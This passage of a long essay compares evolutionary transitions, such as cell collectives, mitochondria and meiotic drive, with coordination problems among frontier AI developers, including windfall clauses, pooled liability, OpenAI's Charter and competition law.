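Once the mixture of collective sizes is constant, the average number of cells per collective is constant too. For example, 50 collectives of one cell and 50 of eight cells contain 450 cells. If the number of collectives doubles and the mixture stays the same, the number of cells must double to 900. Cells and collectives therefore have the same long-run growth rate, whatever the cells do for one another. Their fitnesses, measured this way, could differ only if collectives could keep getting larger or smaller forever, which Bourrat and colleagues consider unrealistic.

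On this account, the fitness of cells and the fitness of collectives only appear to decouple because of how researchers measure cell fitness. One method counts cell divisions inside a collective and ignores the birth and death of collectives. Another estimates how a cell would do alone. Either measure can fall while the fitness of collectives rises, because each leaves out events that affect the collectives. Sterile body cells do not contradict the proof, because its count includes the germ cells they help to reproduce.

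In his 2022 chapter, Michod answers a 2019 version of this criticism. He admits that the word "transfer" may wrongly suggest that total fitness stays the same, but he defends decoupling as a comparison with counterfactual fitness. A germ cell survives poorly alone and a body cell cannot reproduce alone, yet together they form a successful organism.

Much of the remaining dispute is about words. Both sides accept that actual cell fitness and actual group fitness agree when measured over the same events, which Shelton and Michod called "mathematically equivalent ways of bookkeeping" in 2014. Both also accept that specialised cells may do badly alone. Bourrat and colleagues object to describing this as a transfer of fitness from cell to group, because the fitness a cell would have alone is hypothetical and so cannot be transferred.

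They also argue that the loss of counterfactual fitness does not explain how a group evolves. When researchers selected yeast for settling quickly in liquid, the cells formed clusters, in which long cells pack better than round ones. If round cells do better alone, the cells in clusters lose counterfactual fitness as they evolve to be long. But long cells would evolve in the clusters even if they also did better alone. Selection in the clusters depends on how well the clusters do, so the loss is a side effect.

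### The *Pseudomonas* experiments

The best-known evidence for decoupling comes from experiments with the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, which Katrin Hammerschmidt and colleagues published in 2014. They made collectives pass repeatedly through two phases, one resembling a body and one resembling a germline, and compared 14 of the evolved lineages with 15 ancestral ones. When evolved collectives competed with an ancestral strain for one collective generation, they persisted better than the ancestral lineages did. But each evolved collective contained fewer cells, which looked like a fall in cell fitness.

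Bourrat and colleagues reject this interpretation, although three of them, including Hammerschmidt, worked on the original experiments. The test of collectives covered a complete generation, including the production of new collectives, whereas the cell counts covered only growth inside a collective. A fair comparison would have counted cells and collectives together over several generations, but this was not practical. The experiments show that selection on collectives changed the bacteria, but they cannot show that success at one level diverged from success at the other.

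Bourrat and colleagues suggest looking at traits instead of fitness. Most of the evolved lineages gained persistence and lost cells, which suggests a tradeoff between the two. Two lineages had evolved a genetic switch that moved them quickly and predictably between the two phases, and they gained persistence without the usual loss of cells. The researchers call this tradeoff breaking and propose it as a sign that a group is becoming an individual.

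A model shows why such escapes might come late. Cells can invest in their collective's survival or its growth, and most mutations improve one at the expense of the other. Selection quickly moves collectives to the best compromise. As it does, the collectives improve while the cells' counterfactual fitness falls, so fitness at the two levels appears to decouple. Rare mutations that improve both survival and growth then take the collectives beyond the old limit, and counterfactual fitness need not fall any further.

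Cyanobacteria provide a natural example. Their photosynthesis releases oxygen, which disables the enzyme they use to capture nitrogen from the air. Some single-celled species therefore photosynthesise by day and capture nitrogen at night. *Anabaena*, which grows as a chain of cells, does both at once, because specialised cells capture nitrogen and exchange it for carbon compounds that other cells make by photosynthesis.

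The evidence from *Pseudomonas* is thin because it rests on two lineages that the researchers reinterpreted years after the experiment. They also point out that organisms break tradeoffs in many settings unrelated to transitions. Tradeoff breaking can therefore count as a sign of a transition only where groups have already formed and selection acts on them.

### An industry's interest and its firms' interests

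If "interest" means growth, the interest of the AI industry cannot separate from the interests of all its firms taken together over the same period. The industry's growth is the average growth of its firms, weighted by their size and adjusted for firms that enter or leave. In the two-bloc example, the mostly careful bloc grew by a factor of 2.70 because its members grew by factors of 2.6 and 3.1.

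The proof about cells applies only partly to industries. An industry does not produce offspring industries, so it has no fitness in the sense that a collective of bacteria does. A young industry may also never reach a stable mixture of firm sizes. If a few firms keep growing while others close, the industry's revenue can rise as the number of firms falls. This compares revenue with a count of firms, so it does not show separation, though it may resemble it.

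One firm's interests can conflict with its industry's even when the industry's growth is not separate from its members' growth. Suppose that a developer in one of the ten-member blocs stops being careful. It gains the careless bonus of 0.5 but loses 0.2 because the bloc's careful share has fallen by a tenth, for a net gain of 0.3. Each of the other nine loses 0.2, so the bloc as a whole loses 1.5. The bloc's growth is still the average of its members' growth, but one member has gained by reducing the bloc's total. Bourrat and colleagues do not model members that cheat in this way, so their result is not evidence that an industry is free of such conflict.

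Other claims of separation may reflect a difference in time scale. A company that releases a model early may gain revenue this quarter but raise the risk of an accident that would harm all developers years later. Comparing the company's results over a quarter with the industry's over a decade repeats the mistake in the *Pseudomonas* comparison. Over the full decade, the company's own losses from the accident also count, and whether the early release is still profitable depends on how much of the harm falls on others.

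A claim of separation could also mean that developers have become so dependent on one another that none could operate alone. That would be closer to Michod's use of the term. Testing it would require evidence of how companies fare after losing access to shared suppliers, standards or customers, because their growth while they still have that access would not settle the question.

Tradeoff breaking suggests that the industry could also reduce conflict by changing how the work is done. In the two-bloc example, a developer gains nothing by becoming careless once the bonus falls to 0.2. A testing method that made AI models safer without delaying their release could lower the bonus that far, and developers would then have reason to use it without an enforcer.

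## Transitions among relatives and among strangers

In 1997 the biologist David Queller named two kinds of evolutionary transition. Fraternal transitions join relatives that do similar things, such as the cells of an animal, which are copies of one another. Egalitarian transitions join unrelated partners that do different things, such as the ancestor of mitochondria and the host cell that took it in. AI developers do similar things but are not relatives, so they lack both kinship, the main source of restraint in fraternal transitions, and different roles, the main source in egalitarian ones.

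### Queller's distinction

Queller, in *Liberté, egalité, fraternité*, compares the two kinds as follows.

| | Fraternal | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | Cells in a body, insects in a colony | Nucleus and mitochondria, genes in a chromosome |
| Members | Alike and interchangeable | Unlike and not interchangeable |
| Do some members give up reproduction? | Yes | No |
| First advantage | Economies of scale | Division of labour |
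| Control of conflict | Kinship | Mutual dependence |
| Source of greater complexity | Members with the same genes develop differently | Partners with different abilities combine |

Relatives start out alike, so at first they gain only from numbers. A clump of algae, for example, is harder for a predator to eat than a single cell. The members can specialise later, and some can stop reproducing because their relatives pass on the same genes. Queller (2000) argued in *Relatedness and the fraternal major transitions* that high relatedness allowed this in both animal bodies and insect colonies.

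Unrelated partners already differ when they meet, so they can benefit from each other's abilities immediately. For example, some marine flatworms have no digestive system and live on what the bacteria inside them produce. But neither partner passes on its genes through the other, so both have to keep reproducing. Rainey adds that such partners become a new individual only if their reproductive interests align and they pass to the next generation together.

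A group can include both relatives and strangers. The mitochondria in a cell are related to one another but not to the nucleus.

### Clones and aggregations

West and colleagues argue that how a group forms largely determines whether a fraternal transition can follow. In a group of genetically identical cells, each cell is as closely related to the other cells' daughters as to its own. If cells from different sources gather into a group, each is more closely related to its own daughters than to the others', so it can gain by reproducing at the others' expense.

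Fisher, Cornwallis and West (2013), in *Group Formation, Relatedness, and the Evolution of Multicellularity*, tested this idea on 168 species. In 149, daughter cells stay with their parent cell, so the group is a clone. In the other 19, separate cells come together. Nine of the 12 clonal lineages included species that can complete their life cycle only as a multicellular body, but none of the five aggregating lineages did. If nine of the 17 lineages were picked at random, all nine would be clonal only about once in 110 tries.

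Clonal species also had about six times as many cell types as aggregating species and were about twice as likely to have sterile cells. Their groups contained roughly 100 times as many cells, but that difference was not statistically significant, because group size varied widely and few lineages aggregate.

The evidence on complex bodies is more limited. Animals, plants, fungi, red algae and brown algae all develop clonally, and according to *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles* (2023), complex multicellularity has evolved only in clonal lineages. But Fisher and colleagues found no significant correlation between relatedness and complexity, and consider five origins too few for a proper test. The environment may also matter. *The evolution of multicellular complexity* (Fisher, Shik and Boomsma, 2020) examines John Bonner's proposal that aggregation evolves more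 often on land and clonal growth more often in water.

Average relatedness cannot be the whole explanation either, because it is 0.98 in natural populations of one slime mould that forms groups by aggregation, according to *Multicellularity in animals* (2022). Starting each generation from a single cell also sorts cheats from cooperators. Cheats in a mixed group can keep living off cooperators, but a group that grows from a cheating cell contains only cheats, so it does badly against other groups and the cheating line dies out.

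Kinship may also explain less in very large groups. *Collective action in the fraternal transitions* starts from the extreme redundancy of bodies and colonies, which contain far more members than any one task needs. If a colony would do almost as well without a particular worker's help, the benefit in Hamilton's rule is small even when relatedness is high. The paper proposes that coercion made such societies possible, which gives suppression a larger role than West and colleagues do. The AI industry has only a few frontier developers (organisations that train models at or near the limit of current capability), so one developer's caution is less redundant than one worker's help.

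### How mitochondria became part of the cell

Mitochondria descend from bacteria that once lived on their own. Human mitochondria keep only 37 genes, while free-living bacteria usually have thousands. Some of the missing genes disappeared because the host already did their work. Others moved to the nucleus. Copies of bacterial DNA entered the host's chromosomes, and once a nuclear copy of a gene worked, the mitochondria could lose the original. The nucleus now holds the genes for more than a thousand proteins that mitochondria use, so mitochondria cannot live outside the cell.

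Moving a gene from the mitochondrion to the nucleus also changed how it could spread. A gene in a mitochondrion can spread by making that mitochondrion copy itself faster than others in the same cell. The cell normally copies each nuclear gene once per division, and fair meiosis gives both versions of a gene an equal chance of being passed on, so a nuclear gene spreads mainly by helping the organism reproduce.

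Most animals and plants inherit mitochondria from only one parent, usually the mother. If both parents contributed, two lineages would meet in each fertilised egg, and the faster-copying one could spread even if it supplied less energy. When only one parent contributes, the mitochondria in an egg are nearly identical, so selection among them has little variation to act on.

These arrangements come close to the single inherited clone that West and colleagues consider important in transitions that join different species. A symbiont inherited this way can reach more hosts only by helping its own host reproduce. Consistent with this, bacterial lineages that evolved from parasites into helpful partners tended to lose the ability to spread between unrelated hosts.

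Where symbionts can still move between hosts, the host may punish or reward them. Legumes give more resources to root bacteria that supply more nitrogen, and some squid expel symbiotic bacteria that don't produce light. West and colleagues think that such sanctions can support cooperation but may not remove enough conflict to allow a major transition.

They also warn against assuming that hosts evolved these controls to create harmony later, because selection favours a control only if it helps the host immediately. Leaf-cutter ants, for instance, remove foreign pieces of fungus from their gardens because incompatible fungi reduce the harvest. As a side effect, this also brings the interests of the ants and their own fungus closer together over many generations.

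### The conflict that remains

Mitochondria depend completely on the cell but can still harm the organism. Many flowering plants produce both pollen and seeds. Their nuclear genes pass through both, but their mitochondria usually pass only through seeds. A mitochondrial gene can therefore spread by stopping pollen production if the plant makes more seeds as a result. Biologists call this loss of pollen cytoplasmic male sterility.

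Suppose a plant produces 100 seeds and its pollen fathers another 100. Each seed inherits half of the plant's nuclear genes, so a given copy of a nuclear gene reaches 100 of the 200 seeds on average. The mitochondria reach only the plant's own 100 seeds. If a mitochondrial mutation stops the plant from fathering seeds but raises its own seed production to 110, the mitochondria gain 10 per cent, while the nuclear gene falls to 55 copies. The plant would have to produce 200 seeds for the nuclear gene to break even.

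In many species, nuclear genes that restore pollen production have evolved in response. The balance between these genes and the ones that prevent pollen production varies from place to place. In natural populations of common thyme (*Thymus vulgaris*), the share of plants that produce seeds but no working pollen ranges from about 5 to 95 per cent.

One-parent inheritance thus reduces conflict among mitochondria but creates conflict between the mitochondria and the nucleus. Mutual dependence keeps the partners together without removing every conflict between them. The same problem could arise among AI developers that need one another but can still gain at one another's expense.

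### Which kind AI developers resemble

AI developers resemble the members of a fraternal group in the work they do. They train similar models and compete for many of the same customers. Because a second developer mostly adds more of what the first already provides, they could gain from economies of scale, for instance by sharing the cost of safety tests. But they have nothing like the shared genes that make one relative's success count partly as another's.

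Statistical relatedness, however, does not require common descent. In the earlier two-bloc example, one bloc had eight careful developers and the other had two. The average careful developer belonged to a bloc that was 68 per cent careful, and the average careless developer to one that was 32 per cent careful. The difference, 0.36, is whole-group relatedness.

Hamilton's rule then gives the same limit as the Price equation did. Each careful developer adds 0.2 to the growth of every developer in its bloc, including itself, for a total of 2. Careful developers become more common overall if the bonus for carelessness is below 0.36 × 2, or 0.72.

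But this relatedness does not give any developer a reason to be careful. A developer that becomes careless does not make its neighbours careless, so it still benefits whenever the bonus is above 0.2. The cells of a clone inherit the same behaviour, and a cell usually departs from it only through mutation, whereas a company can change its policy whenever its managers choose.

Developers also lack the different abilities that hold egalitarian partners together. A developer and a chip maker are more like egalitarian partners, since each needs what the other makes. Two developers could specialise, with one training models and the other testing them, but each would then depend on a partner that could return to competing.

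### Ties that could give developers a shared fate

For developers, a shared fate would have to come from contracts, ownership or outside events. Whether such a tie restrains a developer depends on whether it can leave and whether it can profit at the others' expense while it stays.

Competition law limits the agreements that rivals may make with each other. US law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. EU law names agreements that limit production or technical development among those it prohibits, although it allows exceptions when consumers receive a fair share of the benefits. An agreement among AI developers to train models more slowly could therefore be illegal even if its purpose were safety.

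Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in September 2026 that developers need not wait for an antitrust exemption to start earning public confidence, according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*. His example was a safety case, a documented argument that a planned training run is safe. A company can prepare one alone, and OpenAI now does so before some large runs. His remark does not settle whether rivals could lawfully agree to slow down.

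Many developers buy chips from Nvidia, so an interruption in its supply could harm them all. But sharing a supplier also makes them compete for the same chips. Genes in a cell also compete, for the molecules that read and copy them, and Rainey describes how selection among cells favoured regulation that keeps this competition stable. A chip supplier could similarly regulate competition among developers by selling only to those that met a safety standard.

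Developers can leave a shared chip supplier, but only slowly, as Google has shown by designing its own chips. Competition law allows developers to share a supplier, but it could treat a joint decision to buy fewer chips as a limit on output. If developers persuaded a supplier to cut off a careless rival, the rival could allege an illegal boycott.

Microsoft, which also develops its own AI models, owns about 27 per cent of OpenAI, according to The Fletcher School. That stake works somewhat like a genetic relatedness of 0.27. Microsoft would gain by giving up a dollar of profit if that added more than about $3.70 to OpenAI's value. The tie is one-way, though, because the stake gives OpenAI no share of Microsoft's profits.

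Ownership also does not necessarily bring control over safety. Before OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion and had a right to a capped share of future profits, but it had no seat on the nonprofit board, according to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* (2026). An investor can also leave by selling its shares. For years, the companies' contract also had a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology if OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Willison (2026) reported that the clause appeared to end in April 2026.

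Competition authorities can challenge investments that substantially reduce competition. This complicates any plan to use cross-investment for safety, because a stake in a rival restrains a developer only by weakening its reasons to compete.

**Pooled liability or insurance.** Suppose ten developers agree to split the cost of any accident equally. If one causes $1 billion of damage, it pays $100 million and the other nine pay $900 million. This gives each developer a strong reason to watch the others, but less reason to be careful itself than if it paid for all the damage it caused. A pool therefore needs inspections, or premiums that rise with risk.

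US nuclear operators already share some costs in this way. Under the Price–Anderson Act, they all contribute if an accident at one plant costs more than that plant's own insurance covers. They cannot leave the pool and keep running a large reactor. If a pool for AI developers were voluntary, the safest developers would have the most reason to leave, because they would be paying for everyone else's risks. Sharing losses is less likely to break competition law than using the pool to fix prices or limit what members may train.

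AI developers share a public reputation, so one company's accident could lead customers to distrust every AI product, or governments to restrict every developer. This tie requires no contract, so competition law hardly affects it, and a developer cannot simply opt out. But a developer can try to persuade customers that its own models are safer, and it may even gain if they leave the company that had the accident.

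A shared loss also restrains each developer only a little. If ten equal developers split the harm evenly, each bears a tenth of the damage its own carelessness does to the group. A member of a group of ten strangers has the same small stake.

### OpenAI's promise to assist a rival

In its Charter, published in April 2018, OpenAI made a promise that goes further than any of these ties. If another project that shared its values and took safety seriously came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements.

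The promise would have OpenAI help a rival instead of competing with it, at the point where winning the race might matter most. But it binds only OpenAI, and OpenAI would judge whether a rival was close enough and careful enough. OpenAI could avoid the obligation by deciding that no rival qualified.

The promise also became part of an agreement between OpenAI and the California Attorney General, the *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). It requires the new for-profit company to publish the Charter, which it describes as the principles the company will use to carry out its mission. When deciding safety and security issues, the company's board must consider only that mission, not shareholders' financial interests. Not For Private Gain, a group that campaigned over the restructuring, therefore listed the promise to stop and assist as one that survived.

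However, the agreement contains no separate rule on when OpenAI must help a rival. OpenAI must give the Attorney General 21 days' notice before consenting to a change in the company's formal mission, but that rule does not mention the Charter. It is also unclear whether OpenAI must keep the Charter's October 2025 text or may publish a revised one.

In April 2026, Altman published five new principles without the promise to step aside, and Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer do so. The closest replacement in the passage quoted by The Indian Express' *What does AGI mean for OpenAI now?* is that OpenAI expects to sometimes need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. By June, OpenAI (2026) was describing the five principles as the guide to its work.

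The old clause was still in the Charter on OpenAI's website in August 2026, so OpenAI had not formally withdrawn it. But the clause is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do, because the newer principles commit the company only to some collaboration.

Competition law would complicate the promise even if OpenAI meant to keep it. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but assisting a rival would require an agreement between two leading developers. Authorities might treat that agreement as a merger or a pact not to compete. They would also have to consider whether one combined project would hold too much power.

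In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published in November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman argue for keeping several competitors because commercial competition helps prevent a concentration of power. According to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, the post also calls for shared safety standards, so that more cautious developers do not fall behind. Under that proposal, developers would remain rivals, and common rules would have to limit competition among them, as kinship does among the cells of a body.

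## Fair meiosis and rules that equalise the gains

Fair meiosis limits competition among the genes of an animal or plant by giving them equal chances of being passed on. Windfall clauses, pooled profits and joint research projects would apply the same idea to AI developers, but each would only partly equalise the gains.

### An even chance for each gene copy

Most cells of an animal carry two copies of each chromosome, one from its mother and one from its father. Meiosis is the kind of cell division that produces sperm and eggs, which carry only one copy. A cell first duplicates all its chromosomes. Matching chromosomes from the two parents then pair up and exchange some segments. The cell divides, separating the members of each pair, and both new cells divide again, separating the duplicates. If the parents supplied different versions of a gene, two of the four resulting cells carry one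 version and two carry the other.

In a male, all four cells normally become sperm. In a female, only one becomes an egg, and the rest become polar bodies, which leave no descendants. Chance ordinarily decides which version ends up in the egg, so each still has a probability of 1/2.

If an animal has ten offspring, each of its gene copies reaches five of them on average. If a mutation helps the animal to have twelve offspring, the mutated copy reaches six, and so does every other gene copy in the animal. As long as each copy's chance of transmission stays at 1/2, a gene copy can gain only if the animal has more offspring, and then all the others gain equally. Frank credits the biologist Egbert Leigh with first explaining fair meiosis this way, in 1971. Frank compares fair meiosis to the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose the rules of a society without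 knowing what position they will have in it.

In meiotic drive, a gene or chromosome breaks this rule by getting into more than half of the sperm or eggs. As *Selfish genetic elements* explains, it may end up in the egg more often than in a polar body, or it may kill the sperm that carry the other version. Such a gene can spread even if it does great harm. If it reaches 90 per cent of the offspring but reduces their number from ten to six, it still gets into 5.4 of them on average, more than the five it would reach under fair meiosis. A gene on another chromosome, which still reaches only half the offspring, gets into three instead of five.

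### A chromosome that kills rival sperm

The best-studied driver is Segregation Distorter (SD), a version of the second chromosome in the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*. It carries a shortened duplicate of a gene involved in moving molecules into and out of the cell nucleus. In a male with one SD chromosome and one ordinary one, the duplicate kills developing sperm that carry many repeats of a DNA sequence called Responder. Ordinary chromosomes usually have hundreds of these repeats and SD chromosomes have few, so nearly all surviving sperm carry SD.

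How the duplicate kills sperm is still uncertain. *Disruption of small RNAs and mechanistic variation in Segregation Distorter* (Edvalson, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared two types of SD chromosome. In one type, the testes contained unusually few small RNA molecules made from Responder, and making the flies produce more Responder RNA weakened the drive. Neither was true of the other type. The same driver may therefore work in more than one way, and a gene that stops one type may not stop another.

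Despite its advantage, SD makes up less than 10 per cent of second chromosomes in any population. Chang, Handler and colleagues looked for the reason in 90 inbred strains from North Carolina (*Pervasive suppressors halt the spread of selfish Segregation Distorter*, 2025 preprint). They crossed each strain with flies that carried a strong SD chromosome, then counted how many offspring of the resulting males inherited it. Without suppression, all the offspring did. If fewer than 90 per cent did, they concluded that the strain carried a suppressor.

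Two strains had probably escaped SD by losing most of their Responder repeats. Of the other 88, 74 (84 per cent) showed suppression. The paper's abstract gives a lower count, 52 of 90, but both are more than half. The 90 per cent threshold is generous because it includes strains in which SD still reached 89 per cent of the offspring. A less sensitive Responder may explain some of these cases.

One strong suppressor also greatly benefited males with SD, which averaged 225 offspring with it and 104 without it. However, suppressors are also common in Texas populations without SD, so some may have spread for other reasons.

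### The parliament of genes

Leigh proposed that most of the genome has a common interest in suppressing such genes. A gene on another chromosome gains nothing from SD but loses when the male has fewer young, so selection favours it if it stops the drive. Many more genes could do this than benefit from the drive. Leigh called the genome a "parliament of genes" that prevents "cabals of a few" from profiting at the expense of the rest.

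Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, turned this idea into a model. Their distorter is a gene that increases its own transmission by changing some trait of the organism. For example, a gene on a male's X chromosome can spread by giving him more daughters, because only daughters inherit his X. If an organism has one copy of a distorter of strength *k*, the distorter enters a share (1 + *t*)/2 of its offspring. The organism loses a fraction *c* of its offspring, and both *t* and *c* rise with *k*. The distorter spreads if

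*t*(1 − *c*) > *c*

so the gain in transmission must exceed the loss of offspring. A suppressor spreads if it costs the organism less than the distortion does.

In the worked example, suppression reduces fitness by 0.15, *t* is 0.87*k* and *c* is 0.9*k*^1.5. The distortion reduces fitness by the same amount when *k* is about 0.30.

| Strength (*k*) | Offspring that inherit the distorter | Offspring lost | Outcome |
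|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 59% | 8% | Spreads and persists, because suppression would cost more |
| 0.4 | 67% | 23% | Spreads until a suppressor arises, then disappears |
| 0.6 | 76% | 42% | Never spreads, because it loses more than it gains |

Strong distorters therefore disappear, while weak ones persist. Under these assumptions, suppressing a distorter reduces the organism's offspring by 15 per cent, so a distorter that reduces them by slightly less can persist indefinitely. If suppression reduced offspring by only 1 per cent, the lasting harm could not exceed 1 per cent. Scott and West expect the reduction from suppression to be small in nature, because one known suppressor simply destroys the RNA that the distorter needs to make its protein.

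They also argue that distorters tend to evolve until they provoke their own suppression. A stronger distorter replaces a weaker one as long as the extra transmission makes up for the extra loss of offspring. In one of their examples, suppression begins at a strength of 0.2, and without suppression the distorter would evolve towards 1. But in the table's example, the distorter stops gaining from extra strength at about 0.30, very close to where suppression begins. If it evolved in small steps, it could stop just short of being suppressed.

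The "cabal" consists of all the genes that would benefit from a particular distortion. If it makes up a share *θ* of the genome, and new distorters and suppressors arise at the same rate per gene, the average distortion over time is about *kθ*/(1 − *θ*). In human females, about 4 per cent of genes would benefit from a surplus of daughters, so the average distortion would be about 4 per cent of *k*. If half of the genes benefited, it would equal *k*. The majority usually prevails because suppressors can arise at many more genes than distorters can, so each distorter lasts only a short time. The total number of genes doesn't affect the average, since a larger genome produces more of both.

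The result assumes that a suppressor stops its target completely and reduces its carrier's fitness no more against a strong distorter than against a weak one. It does not cover SD, which gains by killing rival sperm rather than by changing a trait of the fly. A driver of that kind could arise on any chromosome, so no fixed minority benefits. SD supports Leigh's general idea, but sex-ratio distorters are a better test of the model. In wild *Drosophila simulans*, stronger distortion tends to occur with stronger suppression, as the model predicts.

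The majority of genes does not always manage to suppress a selfish minority. *Ancient gene drives* (Price, Verspoor and Wedell, 2019) describes an X chromosome in *Drosophila pseudoobscura* that kills all sperm carrying a Y, so males with it father only daughters. It is more than a million years old and reaches a frequency of about 30 per cent near the US-Mexico border. Researchers have studied it since the 1930s without finding a suppressor, although it seems to do serious harm.

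The driver lies within reversed stretches of chromosome that keep more than 2,100 genes together. Price and colleagues suggest that it picked up extra genes during earlier rounds of suppression, until no simple mutation could stop it. *Consequences of drive on the evolution of genomes and species* (Edvalson and Larracuente, 2025) discusses crosses with a Colombian subspecies that might fit this history, but the genes responsible are still unknown.

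### Windfall clauses

A windfall clause is a promise by an AI developer to donate part of any extremely large profits. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) proposed rates that depend on the developer's profits as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. A developer would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1 per cent of gross world product, 1 per cent on the part between 0.1 and 1 per cent, 20 per cent on the part between 1 and 10 per cent, and 50 per cent on anything above that.

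The winner would pay, and the money would benefit people generally rather than the losing developers. But the winner would keep most of its profits. In an example for 2060, a developer that earns $5 trillion when world product is $268 trillion owes about $488 billion and keeps 90 per cent. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted signatories always to gain by earning more, so that they would have less reason to evade the clause. They designed it mainly to spread the benefits of AI, and at these rates it leaves developers almost as much to compete over as before.

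In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) examined whether a windfall clause could also make developers safer. They used Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman's model of an AI race. Each developer chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1, which is the chance that its AI avoids a disaster if that developer wins. Safety slows a developer down, so the developer with the highest capability minus safety wins. A disaster leaves every developer with nothing.

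If developers know one another's capabilities, the leader chooses a level of safety equal to its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1. Here *e* measures how bad a rival's victory would be, from 0 (as good as winning) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). If the lead is 0.2 and *e* is 0.8, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.25, which means a 75 per cent chance of disaster.

A clause makes losing less bad, because losers also place some value on what the winner donates. Suppose developers value a donated dollar at 80 per cent of a dollar they keep. By the model's formulas, a promise to donate half of the profits raises safety from 0.25 to 0.45, and a promise of 79 per cent raises it to 1. Donating 10 per cent, roughly what the developer in the 2060 example would owe, raises it only to 0.27. To improve safety much, a clause would therefore have to take far more than O'Keefe and colleagues proposed.

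In the model, the clause takes effect only if every developer joins, so no developer loses by signing before its rivals. Real clauses would face legal problems, and *England & Wales & Windfalls* lists a breach of competition law as a possible one. A winner might also become powerful enough to ignore the promise.

No frontier developer appears to have signed a windfall clause as of late 2026. OpenAI once had a related rule, which capped its investors' returns and gave anything above the cap to its nonprofit parent, but it dropped this rule when it restructured in 2025.

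### Pooled profits and joint projects

Developers could equalise their gains more directly by pooling all their profits and dividing them equally. Suppose one of ten developers earns an extra $1 billion by releasing a model early, and $900 million of this comes at its rivals' expense. The pool would grow by only $100 million and the developer's share by $10 million, so it would have little reason to hurry just to take customers from the others.

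But a pool also weakens useful incentives. If a developer spent $200 million on an improvement that added $1 billion to the pool, it would get back only $100 million. Genes avoid this problem because the whole organism bears the cost of what any one gene does. To work in the same way, a pool would have to share costs as well as profits, which would make it close to a merger. The members would also have to fix their shares in advance, because developers would compete to grow if shares depended on size.

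Competition law would be a serious obstacle to such a pool, and no group of frontier developers appears to have formed one by late 2026.

In a joint project, the members share the costs from the beginning. The usual model is CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that its member states jointly fund. The Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* proposes a similar laboratory for AI, under the ultimate control of European countries and trusted partners. Governments would pay for most of such a project. Developers who closed their own projects and joined it would have little left to compete over except influence inside it, but it would have no direct effect on what developers outside it gain from speed.

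Europe has adopted parts of this idea. In 2026, the European Commission chose the EUROPA consortium to build an openly available model in all 24 EU languages. The Italian company Domyn leads it, according to Digital Watch's *EU selects EUROPA consortium to build multilingual frontier AI model*. A separate research institute, RAISE, has €107 million and connects existing teams instead of moving them to one place, according to CADE's *EU launches RAISE virtual institute to coordinate artificial-intelligence research*. The researchers Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens want a single centre, according to CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026).

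Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *Europe's planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers* that France, Germany and the Commission also planned a frontier laboratory, due to launch in late March 2026. Centre for Future Generations' *Frontier AI Initiative* argues that such a laboratory could escape the commercial pressure to "release or perish". That might make its own work more careful. But the European projects are also meant to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign AI, and the Commission presents EUROPA as proof that Europe can "match the best". The projects share gains among their members but add competitors to the wider race, much as fair meiosis limits competition among the genes of one animal without ending competition among animals.

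### Whether most developers could restrain the strongest

Suppose one developer is ahead of nine others and gains most from speed. The nine would benefit from a rule that shared the leader's gains, and in that respect they resemble the majority of the genome. But their interest is in slowing the leader rather than in safety, and each might cut the same corners if that put it in front. An ordinary gene cannot gain from a distortion that favours the X chromosome, whereas any developer could become the one that gains from speed. Developers are therefore more like chromosomes on which a driver such as SD could arise, a case that Scott and West's model leaves out.

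The nine also lack the majority's power. A suppressor works inside the same organism as the distorter and can switch it off directly, but developers cannot make a rival donate or share its profits. If a windfall clause takes effect only when everyone joins, the leader can block it by refusing to join.

Outnumbering the leader is also not enough if the leader has most of the money, chips and researchers. In the genome, the majority wins because it has more chances to produce a suppressor than the minority has to produce a distorter. If the same formula applied to developers, *θ* would be the leader's share of the industry's ability to find ways around the rules. A leader with 10 per cent of that ability would keep the average distortion at 11 per cent of its full strength, and a leader with 40 per cent would keep it at 67 per cent.

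The leader might still agree to a clause, because a disaster would destroy its profits too. In the earlier example, where safety rises from 0.25 to 0.45, donating half its profits raises the leader's expected payoff from 0.25 to 0.41, even though it already expects to win. Bova and colleagues likewise find that developers rarely want to withdraw once they know who is ahead.

This holds only if the leader values a donated dollar at least about 41 per cent as much as a dollar it keeps. Otherwise, donating half leaves it worse off. The disaster must also ruin the leader along with everyone else, rather than mostly harming outsiders.

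Agreement is easier before anyone knows who will win. Bova and colleagues find that a clause agreed at that stage can guarantee full safety and raise every developer's expected payoff, because each is equally likely to be the one that pays. Gene copies are in the same position before meiosis. Once a leader has emerged, the others need either its consent or an authority that can impose the rule.

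## Germline sequestration and licences to train frontier models

Germline sequestration restricts reproduction to the descendants of a few cells set aside early in development. A licensing scheme would similarly let only approved companies train the most capable AI models.

### How an embryo sets germ cells aside

In the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, molecules from the mother mark the future germ cells after four cell divisions, according to *Multicellularity in animals*. Sea urchins mark theirs between the third and fourth divisions, mice about six and a half days after fertilisation, and humans after several weeks. If researchers remove the founding germ cells from an early worm or sea urchin embryo, the animal develops normally but never produces sperm or eggs, because its other cells cannot replace them.

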